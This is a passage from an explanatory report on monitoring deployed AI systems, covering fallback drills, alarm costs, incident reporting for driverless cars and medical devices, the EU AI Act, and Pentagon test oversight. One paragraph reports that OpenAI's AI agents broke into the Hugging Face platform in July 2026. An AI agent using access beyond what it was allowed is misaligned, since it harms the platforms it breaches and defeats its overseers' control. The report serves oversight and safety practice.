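The previous method uses the same weather forecast, so its prediction was also about 150 MW too low. The extra reserves protected the utility because they didn't depend on either method being right. The utility should change its protocol so that the fallback uses a second weather supplier, for the same reason that a drone's monitor needs its own sensor.

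On Friday the engineers add a temperature correction and run the corrected system on the saved inputs from every cold morning that winter. It passes, and 14 days of shadow running begin. If those two weeks are mild, they will provide little evidence of how the system performs in the cold, which caused the trouble. The utility could then resume use only for days above 25°F, and keep the fallback and the reserves for colder days until the corrected forecast has performed well on a few of them in shadow running. The reserves should also stay in place for the first week of normal use, with the chart on its more sensitive setting.

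The decision is harder if engineers never find the cause. When the worst outcome is financial, a longer trial and a narrower operating envelope can partly make up for the missing explanation. An unexplained recovery isn't enough for a fault that could kill someone, because the cause may still be present.

A system can also return to service one use at a time. After its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. In mid-August a significant number were still paused. A utility that uses one language model in five tools could likewise restore the tool that drafts emails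 long before the one that summarizes alarms.

### False alarms and missed failures

The utility's 150 MW of reserves cost $10 per MW for each hour, or $9,000 for six hours. With $1,000 of staff time, the response costs $10,000 a day. If the forecast really has got worse, and nobody responds, suppose the utility runs short for half an hour a day on average. At $100,000 an hour, that costs $50,000. If the reserves prevent the whole loss, buying them pays off whenever the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

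10,000 / 50,000 = 20%

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often the chart raises false alarms. If the forecast gets worse once a year and the chart gives a false alarm every 465 days, about 56% of alarms are real, and the utility should buy reserves at once. If badly set limits cause a false alarm every 30 days, only about 8% are real. The scheduler should then look for stronger evidence before buying reserves, such as whether the previous method did better over the last week.

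The same costs can help the utility choose the alarm limit. If it lowers the chart's limit from 5 to 4, it detects a typical decline about two days sooner, which saves up to $100,000 a year in this example. The lower limit also adds about 1.4 false alarms a year. If each leads to two days of unnecessary reserves, the false alarms cost $28,000 a year, so the lower limit is worth it. In April, when a shortage might cost only $5,000 a day, the reserves would cost more than the loss they prevent. A protocol can therefore require reserves in winter and only an investigation in spring.

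For the drone, the two kinds of error differ much more in cost. Suppose an unnecessary landing costs $200, and the company values preventing a fatal collision at $10 million. The drone should then land whenever the chance of a fatal collision exceeds one in 50,000. But landing is also risky. If one in 100,000 landings kills someone, that adds an expected $100 to the cost of each, and the break-even chance rises to about one in 33,000. A monitor that lands drones several times a day on weak evidence could do more harm than it prevents.

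These calculations are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and the least reliable guess is usually the probability of a real failure. Writing the guesses down still helps, because after a year staff can compare them with what happened.

### How protocols fail, and drills that reveal it

Suppose a forecast has a monthly error limit of 3% and finishes January at 3.3%. The manager argues that the month was unusually cold and raises the limit to 3.5%. The argument may be right, but if the operator accepts it every time, the limit no longer constrains anything. Changes should apply only from the next period, with written reasons and the approval of someone who doesn't run the system. To check whether limits have loosened, an engineer can apply the original ones to the past two years of results. If they would have triggered seven interventions and the current limits only two, managers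 should have to explain the other five. The operator can also show managers the results of an unnamed system and ask what they would do, before revealing that the system is their own.

A protocol that requires the head of operations to approve a shutdown may work during office hours but not at night or on weekends. A test alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday can show whether it does. If the dispatcher spends 50 minutes trying to reach someone, and the system could damage equipment within 15, the dispatcher needs the authority to shut it down. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary. A drill can't fully test that, but managers' reactions to the last few real shutdowns are a good guide.

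Jones and colleagues advise balancing the detection of real problems against alert fatigue. An operator can measure how often staff ignore alarms by mixing test alarms with the system's own and counting how many of the tests staff investigate. If they investigate 11 of 20 over three months, the true share they would investigate is probably between about 32% and 77%. Even this rough estimate is bad enough to act on. The supervisor should know which alarms are tests and be ready to step in before anyone takes a costly or dangerous action because of one. If staff are ignoring alarms, the operator should first review the limits that trigger them, because threatening staff rarely fixes the problem when most of the system's own alarms are false.

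A fallback that has not been tested may not work when it is needed. The old forecasting program may need a password that expired last year, or a data file that nobody produces any more. Switching to the fallback for a whole day each quarter will reveal such problems. The operator should record how long the switch takes, how large the errors are and how much extra work staff have to do. The first test should be on a quiet spring day, but a fallback that works in April may fail in a freeze. The utility can test winter conditions on a simulator with data from a past winter. How long the fallback is in use also matters, because two schedulers may manage a manual process for a day but be exhausted after a week.

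An operator that plans to call the vendor when something goes wrong may find the support desk closed until Monday. The operator can measure this delay with a drill, reporting a realistic fault on a Friday evening and timing how long it takes to reach an engineer who can diagnose it. The contract should allow such tests. If a diagnosis takes nine days, the utility in the example would spend $90,000 on its daily response, a figure it can use to negotiate faster service. The operator should be able to restrict the system and reach the fallback without the vendor's help.

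Drills can themselves cause accidents, so it's sensible to start with a tabletop discussion, move to a simulator and practise on the live system last. Each live drill needs a person who can call it off and a condition for doing so, such as spare generation falling below 400 MW.

A failed drill should trigger an intervention just as a failed measurement does. Managers may have allowed an AI system to act alone because a tested fallback was ready to take over. If that fallback fails a drill, the system should need human approval until the fallback works, even if the AI has performed perfectly.

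## Reporting failures and acting across a whole sector

An AI fault that is rare for one operator can be common across a sector. Suppose 40 utilities use the same alarm assistant, which leaves out an overheating transformer when two substations have similar names. If each utility sees this once in ten years, it will probably treat the omission as a one-off. Across all 40 utilities, though, it happens four times a year, and the first utility to report it could warn the other 39.

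For that to happen, the operator has to tell both the vendor, which can look for the cause, and the regulator, which can find out who else runs the same version. Those operators then restrict the system, under an order if necessary, until the vendor repairs it. Someone also has to prove that the repair works. Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing about incidents among the barriers to every kind of monitoring. In the United States, most of this process already exists for road vehicles and medical devices.

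### What driverless car companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports on automated driving since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which run until April 2028. They apply if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must also report a driverless car's crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing. Most other driverless crashes with property damage above $1,000 go into a monthly report, as do some with less damage.

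The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including the news, even if it hasn't verified the account. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Until June 2025, companies had only one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly about the worst crashes. The longer deadline and other cuts reduced the estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls compulsory reports essential, but the group objected that under the new rules a tow-away alone no longer triggers a report for cars with partial automation.

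Other operators learn less from these reports than NHTSA does. A company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items another operator would need most: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operating envelope, and the description of what happened.

The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to appear in any report. NHTSA's investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses therefore depended on a news story. By contrast, when a Waymo car later struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation that day, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

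### Waymo's school-bus recall

In mid-September 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict other road users' actions. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

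NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a news report that showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus, near students who were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rated the likelihood of other such incidents as high.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. In this industry a recall is the legal process for declaring and correcting a safety defect, so it can come after the repair.

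Waymo could move this fast because it owns all the cars and writes their software. A vendor with 40 utility customers would have to persuade each one to install the update and keep a list of those that hadn't.

The repair soon looked incomplete. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the city's school district sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not have received the update yet.

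The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo had paused or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Pausing for eight hours a day would have been a reasonable fallback, since nobody yet had evidence that the update worked.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January. That is five more illegal passes in about eight weeks, probably including three weeks of holidays. At the old rate, seven or eight would be expected in five school weeks, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The count therefore doesn't establish that the update reduced illegal passes, and the update clearly hadn't ended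 them.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, the remote assistance agent mistakenly answered "No" to the car. The recall had stopped the car from wrongly classifying itself as blocking the bus, but that doesn't help when a person gives it the wrong answer. A test of the repair has to check whether cars still pass stopped buses, whatever the cause.

In November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the update was adequate. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. That is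 encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and someone usually has to film the car for a citation to be issued.

Neither side's argument settles the matter without the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses. Suppose they passed 20 of 10,000 stopped buses before the update and 30 of 60,000 afterwards. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, yet the rate would have fallen by three quarters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to provide the figure needed to calculate the rate, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

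### California's powers to suspend and restrict

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state. Its best-known suspension, of permits held by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, was partly over withheld information. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

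Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so regulators could no longer rely on what the company told them. The DMV said Cruise hadn't disclosed the dragging at their first meeting either, while Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both safety and misrepresentation, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide. It later recalled 950 cars to correct the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

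State rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV respond more precisely, by limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather conditions in which its cars operate, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices can record dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, which the federal order does not cover.

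In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 11 November, the California DMV called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

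The order allowed Waymo to keep operating on ordinary streets. It applied only in California, but Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The state's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). A clear test for lifting it, such as a set number of staged lane closures without an incursion, would help both Waymo and the state.

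### Medical devices

The duty to report is broader for US medical devices than for driverless cars because it covers some failures that hurt nobody. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA publishes reports in its MAUDE database. It can order a recall, although manufacturers usually start one themselves.

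Many failures are never reported. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals' reports to the FDA covered less than 1% of their device problems, and Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals four years later. AI failures can also be hard to recognise, because a wrong output can look like an ordinary error of medical judgement. If a sepsis model gives no alert, the nurse may never learn that it should have. Researchers with access to patient records discovered how poorly Epic's first sepsis model performed.

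Even when failures are reported, the reports may lack necessary detail. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports on devices that use AI. About a quarter described problems that might involve the AI, and another third lacked the information to tell. A required field for the model version and its output would make such reports much more useful.

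Recalls of AI medical devices suggest that operators should watch most closely in the first year after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

The FDA can also approve some software updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what new risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application. For example, a plan for a model that reads chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the model still finds 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. A utility could put similar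 terms in a contract with a forecasting vendor. Such a plan covers only foreseen changes, so it wouldn't help with an urgent repair for an unexpected fault.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices in use, including which measures to track, what should trigger a response and where the data should come from. Comments closed on 1 December. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, and said it would not enforce device rules against some products that recommend a single option to a doctor. If the FDA doesn't treat a product as a device, its maker has no device reports to file. New quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect in February and require manufacturers to collect feedback after a sale. Neither the revised guidance nor the new rules give manufacturers a method for measuring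 an AI model's accuracy in a hospital.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires vendors and operators of high-risk AI systems in many sectors to monitor them and report serious incidents. Under Article 72, the vendor must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires the operator to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk. An operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the vendor first and then the authorities.

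Article 73 gives the vendor 15 days to report most serious incidents to the national authority, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The first report can be incomplete. Before it informs the authority, the vendor may not change the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A vendor that wants to release an urgent fix should therefore report first and keep a copy of the faulty version.

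The definitions leave out much of what a utility does with AI. In electricity supply, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component, which the recitals describe as directly protecting infrastructure, people or property. Software that disconnects equipment before it overheats would probably qualify, but a demand forecast probably wouldn't. The word "irreversible" may also exclude a blackout that ends after six hours, though the vendor would still have to report it if it caused a death or serious damage to property.

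Article 2 exempts aviation products, including drones that fall under EU aircraft design rules, from most of the Act, including the articles on monitoring and incidents. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Those requirements include logging and human oversight but not incident reports, so drone operators have to look to aviation law for reporting rules. Regulation 376/2014 requires reports of serious safety occurrences within 72 hours, but for drones that need no certificate or declaration, it applies only if someone is killed or seriously injured, or a crewed aircraft is involved.

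Most of these requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the start date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly after it. A utility that buys a protection system in 2027 should therefore write monitoring and reporting into the contract.

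### What grid and drone regulators would need

A grid or drone regulator that wanted to trace a fault across its sector would need the items in the table.

| Need | Electricity grids | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI incident | Wrong output that caused an overload or power cut, or would have if nobody had corrected it | Another aircraft detected too late or not at all, even if it passed at a safe distance |
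| Version identifier | Model file, settings and outside data feeds | Flight software, model file, camera and processor |
| Access to records | Inputs, outputs and staff responses, including data held by the vendor | Sensor recordings, manoeuvres and messages to the remote pilot |
| Technical staff | Engineers who can rerun a model on a simulated grid | Engineers who can replay recordings and simulate encounters |
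| Power to restrict use | Order every utility to stop one use of a named version | Ban a named version from certain places or conditions |

Existing and proposed rules provide only part of the information needed to respond to a failure across a sector. NERC's event reports don't cover wrong advice from an AI system. The proposed Part 108 omits the software version from its list of required data. New York's inventories could show which utilities to warn, but not what went wrong.

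The definition of a reportable failure needs a threshold, because a utility can't file a report for every poor forecast. A regulator might require a report when an AI error overloads a line or leaves the utility more than 500 MW short, or would have done so if staff hadn't caught it. Errors caught in time should count because the same error may get past a more tired shift elsewhere.

NHTSA's request to Waymo is a good model for access to records. It asked for the exact software version in each incident, video from 30 seconds before the incident to 30 seconds after, any video of remote assistance, and a reconstruction of what the car had planned to do and what it had expected others to do. Waymo also had to list every relevant change to the system since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. A grid regulator could ask for the alarms an AI assistant received, the summary that staff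 saw, and all updates to the assistant before and after the incident.

Regulators need specialist staff who can understand these reports. The files for both the school-bus investigation and the Santa Monica crash name the same NHTSA investigator, so such staff may be scarce even at a regulator with years of experience in this field. A small state utility commission may need to share engineers with other states or borrow them from a national laboratory.

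NERC and the FAA have different powers to act across a whole sector. NERC can send alerts to the whole industry, and the more serious ones require utilities to report what they have done. An alert would be a quick way to warn everyone using a faulty model. But NERC's authority covers only companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, so it can't order a software vendor to recall a product. The FAA can issue binding directives for certified aircraft, and it can change or cancel the waivers that many commercial drones need. To restrict one version of an AI system across all operators, it would first have to know which of them use it.

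### Voluntary and compulsory reports

Aviation has the best evidence for protected voluntary reports. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts confidential accounts from pilots, controllers and others, removes their names and publishes the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Without similar protection, a dispatcher who accepted an AI system's bad advice and corrected the mistake two minutes later has little reason to tell a regulator, and nobody else may know it happened.

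Voluntary reports can't show how often a system fails, however. If one drone model has 30 reports and another has five, the first may be more dangerous, or its operators may report failures more often. A company may also leave out the failures that would cost it the most. Compulsory reports reduce both problems if they come with penalties and a count of hours or uses, but companies can still leave out important facts, as Cruise did when it omitted the most important one from a required report.

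A sector probably needs both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Reports should be compulsory for a short list of serious outcomes and for any fault that makes an operator withdraw or restrict an AI system, because that decision is easy to verify and other users need to know about it quickly. Near misses and staff mistakes suit a voluntary system run by a body that can't punish anyone. The protection should cover what a person writes in the report, but not the AI system's logs. Otherwise, a company could keep evidence from investigators by reporting it voluntarily.

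## Who does the testing, and what organisations can share

A warning from another operator is useful only to an organisation with people who can understand the warning, test their own version of the AI system and switch that system off. This takes the six jobs in the table, though one person can hold several. Figures in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

| Job | Work | What can go wrong without it |
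|---|---|---|
| System owner | Answers for the system and keeps its requirements up to date | Use spreads beyond the operating envelope |
| Test engineer | Designs and runs tests, and works out how much the results prove | Managers mistake a lucky month for a reliable system |
| Sector expert, such as a dispatcher or remote pilot | Supplies correct answers and decides which errors matter | A missed transformer alarm counts the same as a misspelt station name |
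| Data engineer | Keeps logs, data feeds and old versions usable | Nobody can reproduce a result |
| Human-factors specialist | Tests how staff use the output when they are busy or tired | The model passes, but staff accept its bad advice |
| Person with authority to stop use | Restricts the system or switches it off | A bad result leads only to a meeting |

### Who must be independent of whom

The test engineer shouldn't report to the system owner. If the owner has promised the board that a forecasting tool will save $2 million a year, and also sets the engineer's pay, the engineer will tend to pass borderline results. The engineer could report to the head of safety instead. The person who can stop the system should also have little stake in the promised savings, which is one reason to give that authority to the staff on duty.

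Sector experts and data engineers can work in the owner's team, because few other people know the system well enough. Experts should write down their own answer before they see the AI's, since it's easy to agree with an answer already on the screen. Data engineers who help train a model shouldn't have access to the secret test cases. The vendor's engineers can help explain a failure, but they shouldn't decide whether it counts as one.

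### How many people it takes

A desk staffed at all hours needs 8,760 hours of work a year. If each person works 35 hours a week and is away for six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, they work 46 × 35 = 1,610 hours. The desk therefore needs 5.4 people, or six in practice. At $150,000 each, they cost $900,000 a year. A utility with 20,000 customers would have to charge each of them $45 a year to cover this.

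A small utility can usually avoid this cost because it already has a dispatcher on duty at all hours, who can receive automatic alarms and switch the system to its fallback. The tests themselves can take place during office hours. If the utility has three AI systems and each needs four days of testing a month, testing takes 144 days a year, or about 60% of one engineer's time. This arrangement works only if the dispatcher can start the fallback alone. If an engineer has to diagnose the problem first, the utility needs an engineer on call, or it should give the system less authority.

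A drone company that flies from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day needs 84 hours of cover a week, which takes three people. It can probably use the remote pilots it already has. Independent testing is harder to arrange, because in a company of eight people the chief pilot may own the system, test it and approve the results. The company could hire an outside engineer for 15 days a year or exchange engineers with another operator. An exchange is cheaper, but two companies that check each other's work may both be lenient.

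### Barriers inside organisations

Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", and Rao and colleagues report that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of these costs. Qualified staff are also hard to find. One participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". A utility may find it quicker to teach statistics to an interested dispatcher than to teach a newly hired data scientist how the grid works.

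Competition also discourages testing. One participant criticised AI companies that "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences. Another said that vendors have no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers want them and will pay for them. A utility can require logs and test access in its call for bids, so that a vendor who leaves them out doesn't gain a price advantage.

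Internal rules can slow testing too. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the rules on human subjects, and months more before a new employee could start. A utility that wants to test how tired dispatchers use an AI assistant could face similar delays. To reduce them, the utility could approve a standard test design once and let engineers reuse it within its limits.

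Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. Suppose engineers review 5% of the 10,000 power-line photographs that a model examines each month. At two minutes each, those 500 photographs take about 17 hours. If the programme grows to 200,000 photographs a month, reviewing 5% takes about 333 hours.

The precision of a measured error rate depends almost entirely on how many photographs the engineers check, so they don't need to review 5% of them to measure the model's. A random sample of 500 works about as well for 200,000 photographs as for 10,000. But the sample won't find most of the individual errors. If the model misses a defect in 1% of the 200,000 photographs taken each month, it misses 2,000 defects, and the sample will contain about five of them. If a missed defect could start a wildfire, the utility shouldn't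 expand the programme faster than it can add other safeguards.

### Vendor, operator, laboratory or regulator

| Tester | Access | Independence | Sector knowledge | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The whole model, but little local data | Low, because it sells the product | Broad, but weak on any one site | Spread over all customers | Can repair every copy |
| Operator | Live data, staff and outcomes, but rarely the model itself | Medium, because it has already paid for the product | High for its own site | High and continuous | Can stop its own use |
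| Independent laboratory | Whatever the contract allows | High, unless the vendor pays and controls publication | Varies | High per test, but customers can share it | Usually none |
| Regulator | Can often demand records | High, but open to political pressure | Good on the sector, often weak on AI | Taxpayers or industry fees | Can often order restrictions |

The operator has to do the routine measurement, because it is the only one of the four that sees the system, its users and the outcomes every day. Outside tests are a useful check on the operator, but one workshop participant said that they "are often one-off events". A laboratory's contract should cover retests after each update.

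Another participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A laboratory that finds a dangerous fault can't switch anything off. Its contract should therefore let it warn operators and the regulator directly, without the vendor's permission.

Testers who are more independent of a system's developer often have less access to the system. Seif and colleagues argue that many methods for testing AI don't suit US defence projects, because the organisations that develop the systems are separate from the government organisations that test them. For example, a tester who receives only a sealed product can't use a method that examines the model's internal weights.

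### How the Pentagon organised AI testing

The US Department of Defense has tried to combine independent testers with shared methods, but it started late. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and no senior official with the authority and resources to champion it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had not yet published formal department-wide guidance on AI.

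The National Academies also found no clear line between developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specifications, and operational testing, which checks whether it works for its users in realistic conditions. Traditionally, a weapon passes developmental testing before operational testing starts. This order does not hold for a model that engineers keep retraining after it enters service.

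DOT&E addressed part of the problem in December 2024 with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which requires testing to continue while a system is in service. Developers and testers share one set of test data so that both evaluate the model consistently. Testers keep a second set secret from the developers. This second set shares no cases with the other data, includes conditions the model hasn't encountered, allows for faulty inputs and grows over time. The manual excludes generative AI because test procedures for it were not yet mature, so it would be little help in testing a control-room assistant built on a language model.

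The department's AI office, then called the CDAO, produced shared guidance and tools. Its *Pathway to AI Readiness* links to separate frameworks for testing the model, the integrated system, its human users and its performance in operations. The office also runs JATIC, a programme that develops common test software. Kitware, a contractor on the programme, writes in *CDAO JATIC* that individual defence projects had been building their own tools, with little guarantee that these would work together.

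CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) states the aim of letting testers without AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". That would greatly help a small team, although the remaining 10% to 20% probably includes the hardest problems. The National Academies describe how a developer on Project Maven, a military AI project, cut the time to evaluate vendors' models from months to hours. But such evaluation tools mostly measured the accuracy of image-recognition models in isolation, and did much less to test whole systems.

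### What the 2025 cuts changed

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, which he said performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former officials thought the cuts could get weapons into service sooner but risked the loss of critical independent oversight. According to CBS News, no weapon can legally go into full production without the office's approval. The office kept that power after the cuts, but with far fewer staff.

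The DOT&E posts listed in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Other accounts put the number before the cuts at 118 or 126, so the initial reduction was between 66% and 76%. The number of weapons programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 to 173.

By GAO's figures, each post covered about three programmes before the cuts, nearly six just after them and about four in January 2026. The workload then fell only because the office dropped 92 of its 265 programmes. If it had kept them all, each post would still cover nearly six.

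Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented problems. Staff have an interest in a larger office, but GAO also concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, although it found that some processes had become simpler. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because work stopped on a contract with the outside institute that managed the data. GAO suggested considering whether the department needs its own data store. A utility could lose access to its logs in the same way if its vendor keeps all of them.

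The office's work has become harder for outsiders to check. In an August 2026 letter, two members of Congress wrote that all its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress had also ordered a report on how the cuts affected testing, but DOT&E had not submitted it by May, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

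In August 2025 the department placed its AI office under the research and engineering chief, partly to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). That pressure may make it harder for the office, which writes test methods, to insist on slow tests. On 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, and its existing programmes are to continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Experts have since urged it to share more with the public, as it used to (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

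Staff shortages extend beyond DOT&E. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026. The Pentagon now has the methods that the National Academies found missing in 2023, at least for older kinds of AI, but fewer independent testers to apply them.

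### The case for shared frameworks

Organisations can save a lot of work by sharing tests. Suppose ten small utilities buy the same alarm assistant. Each needs 100 days a year to design tests and build general cases, and 20 days to test the assistant on its own grid. If each works alone, they need 1,200 days in total, or about five full-time engineers. If they share the test design and general cases, they need 300 days, or about 1.3 engineers.

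Shared tests also let buyers compare products and let organisations learn from one another's mistakes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that US agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, so many are probably making the same first-time mistakes.

### The case against

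The first objection in the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed is that monitoring depends on how an organisation uses a system. A single shared score would not show that an assistant that handles only transformer alarms could be valuable in a control room where staff know its limits, but dangerous in one where they expect it to cover everything.

Standards also go out of date quickly. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that standards produced today "are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". The Pentagon's manual was out of date from the start, because generative AI was already in wide use.

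Shared tests can also lose their value once companies care too much about the score. Workshop participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A shared test gives every vendor a reason to tune its product to the same published cases.

Keeping test data secret reduces this problem. In August 2026, NIST launched AITE, a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026). The programme starts with image analysis. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* adds that AITE will run in four phases and is open to organisations that supply data as well as those that supply models.

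A vendor can inflate its score by taking a test repeatedly, even if the test cases are secret. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a model, each of which is right 90% of the time, to a test with 400 cases. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average, and the vendor can advertise that figure. Similar versions tend to make the same errors, which makes the effect smaller. Testers should limit the number of attempts and test the chosen version again on new cases.

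### Common methods with local cases

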